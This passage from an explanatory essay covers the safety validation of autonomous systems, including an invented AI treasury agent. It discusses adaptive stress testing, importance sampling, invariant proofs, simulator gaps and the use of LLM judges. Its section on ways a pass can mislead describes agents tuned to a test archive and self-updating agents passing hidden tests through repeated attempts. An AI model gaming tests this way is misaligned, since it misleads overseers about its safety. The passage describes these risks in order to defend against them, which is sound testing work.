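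Software testers have met this problem in fuzzing, where they feed a program huge numbers of generated inputs to make it fail. Böhme and Liyanage (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, found that risk estimates designed for random inputs are much too low when the fuzzer adapts its inputs to what it has seen. The fuzzer becomes more likely to find a particular error as it learns, so finding no errors early on is a poor guide to later results. A tester who relies on these estimates might need to run the fuzzer for orders of magnitude longer to reach the intended level of risk.

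The developers can test how reliably their search finds faults by running it on a version with a known fault, such as version 3. If nine out of ten searches find version 3's short-notice fault, a search that finds no violations in version 4 is some evidence that it has no similar fault, but very weak evidence if only one in ten does.

The share of archive cells with violations also doesn't measure how often the agent fails, because the cells are not equally likely and each shows only the worst scenario found there. Suppose the elites in 12 cells of the 48-cell archive break a bound. If real conditions fall into those 12 cells 1 percent of the time, and one scenario in 50 within them breaks a bound, the failure rate is 0.02 percent, not 25 percent. A better search could also find violations in more cells without any change in the agent.

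Tests of an aircraft collision-avoidance system show that a search can find failures far more often than random sampling does. In *Adaptive Stress Testing*, Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) searched for near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The search found near collisions in 18 of 100 simulated encounters. When a later prototype was tested on nearly six million randomly sampled encounters, 0.017 percent produced one, about a thousandth of the search's rate. Most of the gap probably comes from the method rather than the change of prototype, because the search had 2,000 attempts per encounter to find a dangerous combination of manoeuvres.

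In the other 82 encounters, Lee and colleagues could not tell whether a near-collision was impossible or the search had missed it. Random sampling with the same computing time found no near-collisions, so a short random run with no violations can also be falsely reassuring. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) evaluates its search by the share of tests that ended in failure, and estimates the probability of failure separately.

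### Methods that keep track of likelihood

Adaptive stress testing searches for the most likely failure and assigns a probability to every scenario it tries. In Lee and colleagues' version, the search chooses the random events in a simulation one step at a time, and each step adds the logarithm of the chosen event's probability to the scenario's score. At the end, the score gets a bonus if the system failed, or a penalty that grows with the distance from failure if it didn't. The logarithms add up to the logarithm of the whole scenario's probability, so the highest-scoring failure is the most likely one.

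Suppose two price paths both break the treasury agent's capital bound. One has two bad days, each with a probability of 5 percent, so the whole path has a probability of 0.25 percent. The other has a terrible day with a probability of 0.1 percent and an ordinary day with a probability of 90 percent, so its probability is 0.09 percent. The search would prefer the first path because it is more probable.

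The most likely failure may account for only a small part of the risk. If one route to a breach has a probability of one in 10,000 and a thousand other routes have one in a million each, the thousand together are ten times as likely. *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (Corso, Du and colleagues, 2019) also reports that adaptive stress testing tends to repeat the same types of failure and to find ones that no driver could avoid. Adding knowledge about driving to the reward produced a wider range of failures.

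Lee and colleagues compared two collision-avoidance systems with a variant that would suit a gate. They searched for encounters in which only the new system failed, and found 28 such paths among the 27,000 returned. When they searched for encounters in which only the older system failed, they found 39. These counts are not failure rates, but both searches used equal effort, and the result agrees with random-sampling studies that found the new system safer.

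#### Reweighting the failures

Importance sampling does estimate a failure rate. The testers deliberately draw dangerous conditions more often than they occur, then correct for having done so. If a scenario x has probability p(x) in reality and q(x) in the test, each failure counts as p(x)/q(x) failures. The estimate is

(1/N) × the sum of p(x)/q(x) over all runs that failed,

where N is the total number of runs. The next table applies this to 1,000 invented runs of the treasury agent. Within each row, the generator draws the details with realistic probabilities.

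| Conditions | Real probability | Runs | Breaches | Weight | Weighted breaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither shock | 96.9% | 200 | 0 | 4.845 | 0 |
| Bond crash only | 2% | 300 | 15 | 0.067 | 1.0 |
| Failure of A only | 1% | 300 | 30 | 0.033 | 1.0 |
| Both | 0.1% | 200 | 120 | 0.005 | 0.6 |

In the last row, for example, the testers drew 20 percent of their runs from conditions that occur 0.1 percent of the time, so each breach in those conditions has a weight of 0.001/0.2, or 0.005. In total, 165 runs (16.5 percent) broke a bound, but the weighted breaches add up to 2.6, so the estimated failure rate is 0.26 percent.

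The estimate is weakest in the first row, where 200 runs without a violation are still compatible, by the rule of three, with a failure rate of up to 1.5 percent in conditions that hold nearly all the time. A single violation there would have almost tripled the estimate. Corso and colleagues' survey describes large weights as a sign of a badly chosen test distribution. In this case, the testers should use more of their runs to test ordinary conditions.

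The method works only if the test can produce every scenario that leads to failure. If the generator never creates a payment outage, weighting can't correct for that. The testers also have to know q(x), the chance of generating each scenario, which in a quality-diversity search depends on everything already in the archive. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) proposes, as future work, adapting a correction that ecologists use when their early finds determine where they look next. A simpler approach is to use the archive to decide which conditions to oversample, then fix the proportions and draw new scenarios.

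Real probabilities are harder to estimate for economic shocks. If a bond crash and A's failure coincided 1 percent of the time instead of 0.1 percent, the estimate would rise from 0.26 to 0.8 percent. A report should therefore give the number of runs and breaches in every row, so that readers can use their own probabilities. For a kind of rule that has never existed, there may be no defensible probability, in which case the developers can claim only that they found no violation.

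### When can a violation be ruled out?

Developers usually prove an invariant by showing that it holds at the start and that every possible operation preserves it. It then holds after any sequence of operations.

The treasury company's limit of 10 on any claim is a good candidate for proof. All claims start at or below 10, and fixed code refuses any loan that would take one higher. But trying to finish the proof would reveal a gap, because interest also increases a claim. A permitted loan of 10 at 4 percent grows to 10.4 within a year. The developers could close the gap by making the code count future interest before it approves a loan.

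Code can protect free cash in the same way. If it blocks every payment that would leave less than 13, a deposit of 5 can't push free cash below 8, as long as nothing else can take money without the agent's order. This holds whatever the language model decides, because the proof is only about the code around it.

Code can't protect capital from falling markets, but for version 1, which does nothing in a crisis, a proof is still easy. If b is the fall in bond prices and A fails, its capital is

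20 − 4 − 60b.

In the committee's range, b is at most 0.12, so capital is at least 8.8 and no search is necessary. For an agent that trades, capital depends on thousands of decisions that no such formula describes. Corso and colleagues noted in 2020 that researchers could verify properties of small neural networks, but that networks with millions or billions of parameters were generally too large to verify. Lee and colleagues add that when a program fails to find a proof, the property may or may not hold, and that people often simplify a system to make a proof possible.

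A dense enough grid of tests could also be a proof, but only if the developers knew how much the margin can change between neighbouring scenarios. Testing ten values for each of the nine treasury settings would require a billion runs. Even then, a sudden loss like the one B's bankruptcy caused could fall between two grid points.

It therefore makes sense to move as many bounds as possible into short pieces of code that every action must pass through, and to prove that this code enforces them. Stress tests can then be used for whatever has not been proved. A proof depends on its assumptions about the world, so the formula for version 1 would be wrong if A's creditors recovered less than half their money.

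### Four ways a pass can mislead

#### The simulator leaves something out

If the simulator can't represent a failure, no number of runs will reveal it. The treasury simulation, for example, leaves out sales by other companies' agents, so it can't show failures caused by those sales. In *From Research to Practice* (Song, Nouri and colleagues, 2026), practitioners at a car company rated 12 open questions about testing automated driving. The credibility of simulators scored 4.2 out of 5. Only two questions scored higher, both at 4.4, and they concerned systems that use a single model from sensors to steering.

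The best check on a simulated result is to repeat the test outside the simulator, as Bhatt and colleagues did when they re-ran failures on a real robot arm. When a run shows no violations, engineers have to replay scenarios that the agent passed, especially those it passed by the smallest margins, in a simulator built by someone else. They should also check that each simulator reproduces the losses of past crises.

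Omissions from a simulator can make a system look worse as well as better. Lee and colleagues' simulator left out the early warnings that pilots receive about nearby traffic, so it exaggerated the chance of sudden manoeuvres towards another aircraft.

Cautious deployment provides evidence that no simulator can. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity* describes a method for autonomous vehicles in which developers limit early use and expand it as the vehicles build a record of safe operation. The treasury company could let version 4 manage €1 million before it manages all the company's money. A quiet year would reveal little about crises, but it could expose errors in how the simulator models ordinary payments.

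#### The measures miss the failure

Random draws give some protection here because they don't depend on anyone's choice of measures. They can also show how much unfamiliar behaviour remains. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, estimate the chance that the next random test will reach new code. They count the runs that reached code no other run reached, and divide by the total number of runs. If 15 of the 3,000 treasury runs did this, about 0.5 percent of further runs should reach something new.

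An older estimate counts pieces of code instead of runs. In Lee and Böhme's worked example, one run that enters a rarely used branch raises the older estimate from 0.04 to 10.21, which is impossible for a probability, while their estimate rises only from 0.02 to 0.03. On eight real programs, their estimate's typical error was a fifth of the older one's.

For ordinary software, this figure can serve as an upper limit on the risk of an undiscovered bug. But a language model can make a new mistake without running any new code, so for the treasury agent the figure only indicates whether to keep searching.

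A second team with its own generator and measures is a stronger check. Suppose the first team finds 20 kinds of failure in an old version and the second finds 15, including 10 that the first also found. The first team has then found two-thirds of the second team's kinds. If it also found two-thirds of all kinds, there are 30. The teams have found 25 between them, so they missed five. Teams that tend to miss the same kinds of failure would overlap more, which would make this estimate of missed kinds too low.

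In the road-design competition, a typical run of even the winning tool missed most of the variety that the tools found together, which supports using several generators.

#### The developers have tuned the system to the archive

An agent that has learned from the archive may pass its scenarios without being any safer in others, just as most of the specialised trading programs lost their advantage on new data.

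The usual remedy is to keep some test scenarios hidden. If a random generator produces them, the developers can know exactly how the generator works as long as they don't know the seeds for the next test. When a hidden scenario breaks the agent, the developers need to see it to fix the fault. That scenario should then move to the archive, and a new draw should replace it.

Hidden scenarios still lose value if a system makes many attempts. By the rule of three, 300 clean draws put an upper bound of about 1 percent on the failure rate, at 95 percent confidence. An update whose true failure rate is 1 percent therefore has a 5 percent chance of passing all 300. If an agent proposes 20 such updates, the chance that at least one passes is 63 percent, even with new draws each time. To keep that overall chance at 5 percent, each update must have only a 0.25 percent chance of passing, which requires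 about 600 clean draws per update. An agent that rewrites itself every night would need many more draws in total.

#### A language model judges the result

A program can check the three treasury bounds by comparing numbers, but an invariant such as "the agent never gives an auditor a false reason for a trade" needs a judge. When language models repeated Wang and Saxena's ratings of trading agents, the results often differed, so the testers shouldn't assume that a judge is accurate.

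Evaluators can measure the judge's miss rate by planting known breaches among the transcripts. If the judge catches all 60 planted breaches, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 5 percent on its miss rate. If it then finds nothing in 3,000 real transcripts, the upper bound on the breach rate is about 0.105 percent, compared with 0.1 percent for a judge that misses nothing. If it catches only 30 of the 60, the bound is about 0.2 percent.

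This correction assumes that real breaches resemble the planted ones. A judge based on the same model as the agent might accept the same bad excuse every time. The testers should use a different model as the judge and have people read a random sample of the transcripts it approved.

### What should a report state?

Song and colleagues found that practitioners wanted a common framework for comparing test methods. Of the 17 relevant studies they selected from 1,389 papers, only one addressed how to argue that testing is complete. It remained unclear how much coverage to aim for and how coverage relates to safety. A report therefore has to give another team enough detail to reach its own judgement. This could be the entry for version 4:

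| What to state | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Claim | At most 0.15% of scenarios in the range break a bound (95% confidence, allowing for four attempts) |
| System | Treasury agent 4, frozen on 1 December 2026 |
| Bounds | Capital and free cash at least 8, no claim above 10 |
| Range | Market distance up to 3, half of A's debts recovered, deposit up to 5 |
| Random runs | 3,000 new draws, no breaches; probabilities attached |
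| Search | CMA-MAE, 10,000 runs, 41 of 48 cells filled, smallest scaled margin 0.06 |
| Known-fault check | Found version 3's fault in 9 of 10 searches |
| Earlier attempts | Three rejected proposals |
| Simulators | Two, from separate teams; neither includes other companies' sales |
| Judge | None |
| Exclusions | 12 scenarios in which a rule took effect before its announcement |

The claim is 0.15 percent rather than 0.1 percent because the developers had four chances to pass. The seven empty cells should be explained if anyone knows why they are empty. The other team should also receive the seeds and the stored scenarios, with any restrictions needed to keep them from an attacker.

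Exclusions matter because testers often redefine failure after they see the first results, sometimes for good reasons. In *Green Urban Mobility with Autonomous Electric Ferries*, Vatle, Eriksen and Mengshoel used adaptive stress testing on a small passenger ferry that avoids other boats by changing speed. Most of the first failures were boats ramming the ferry while it stood still. The researchers decided these were not collision-avoidance faults, and from then on counted only collisions in which the ferry was moving. Because they described the change, a reader who thinks a ferry should sometimes move out of the way can disagree with it.
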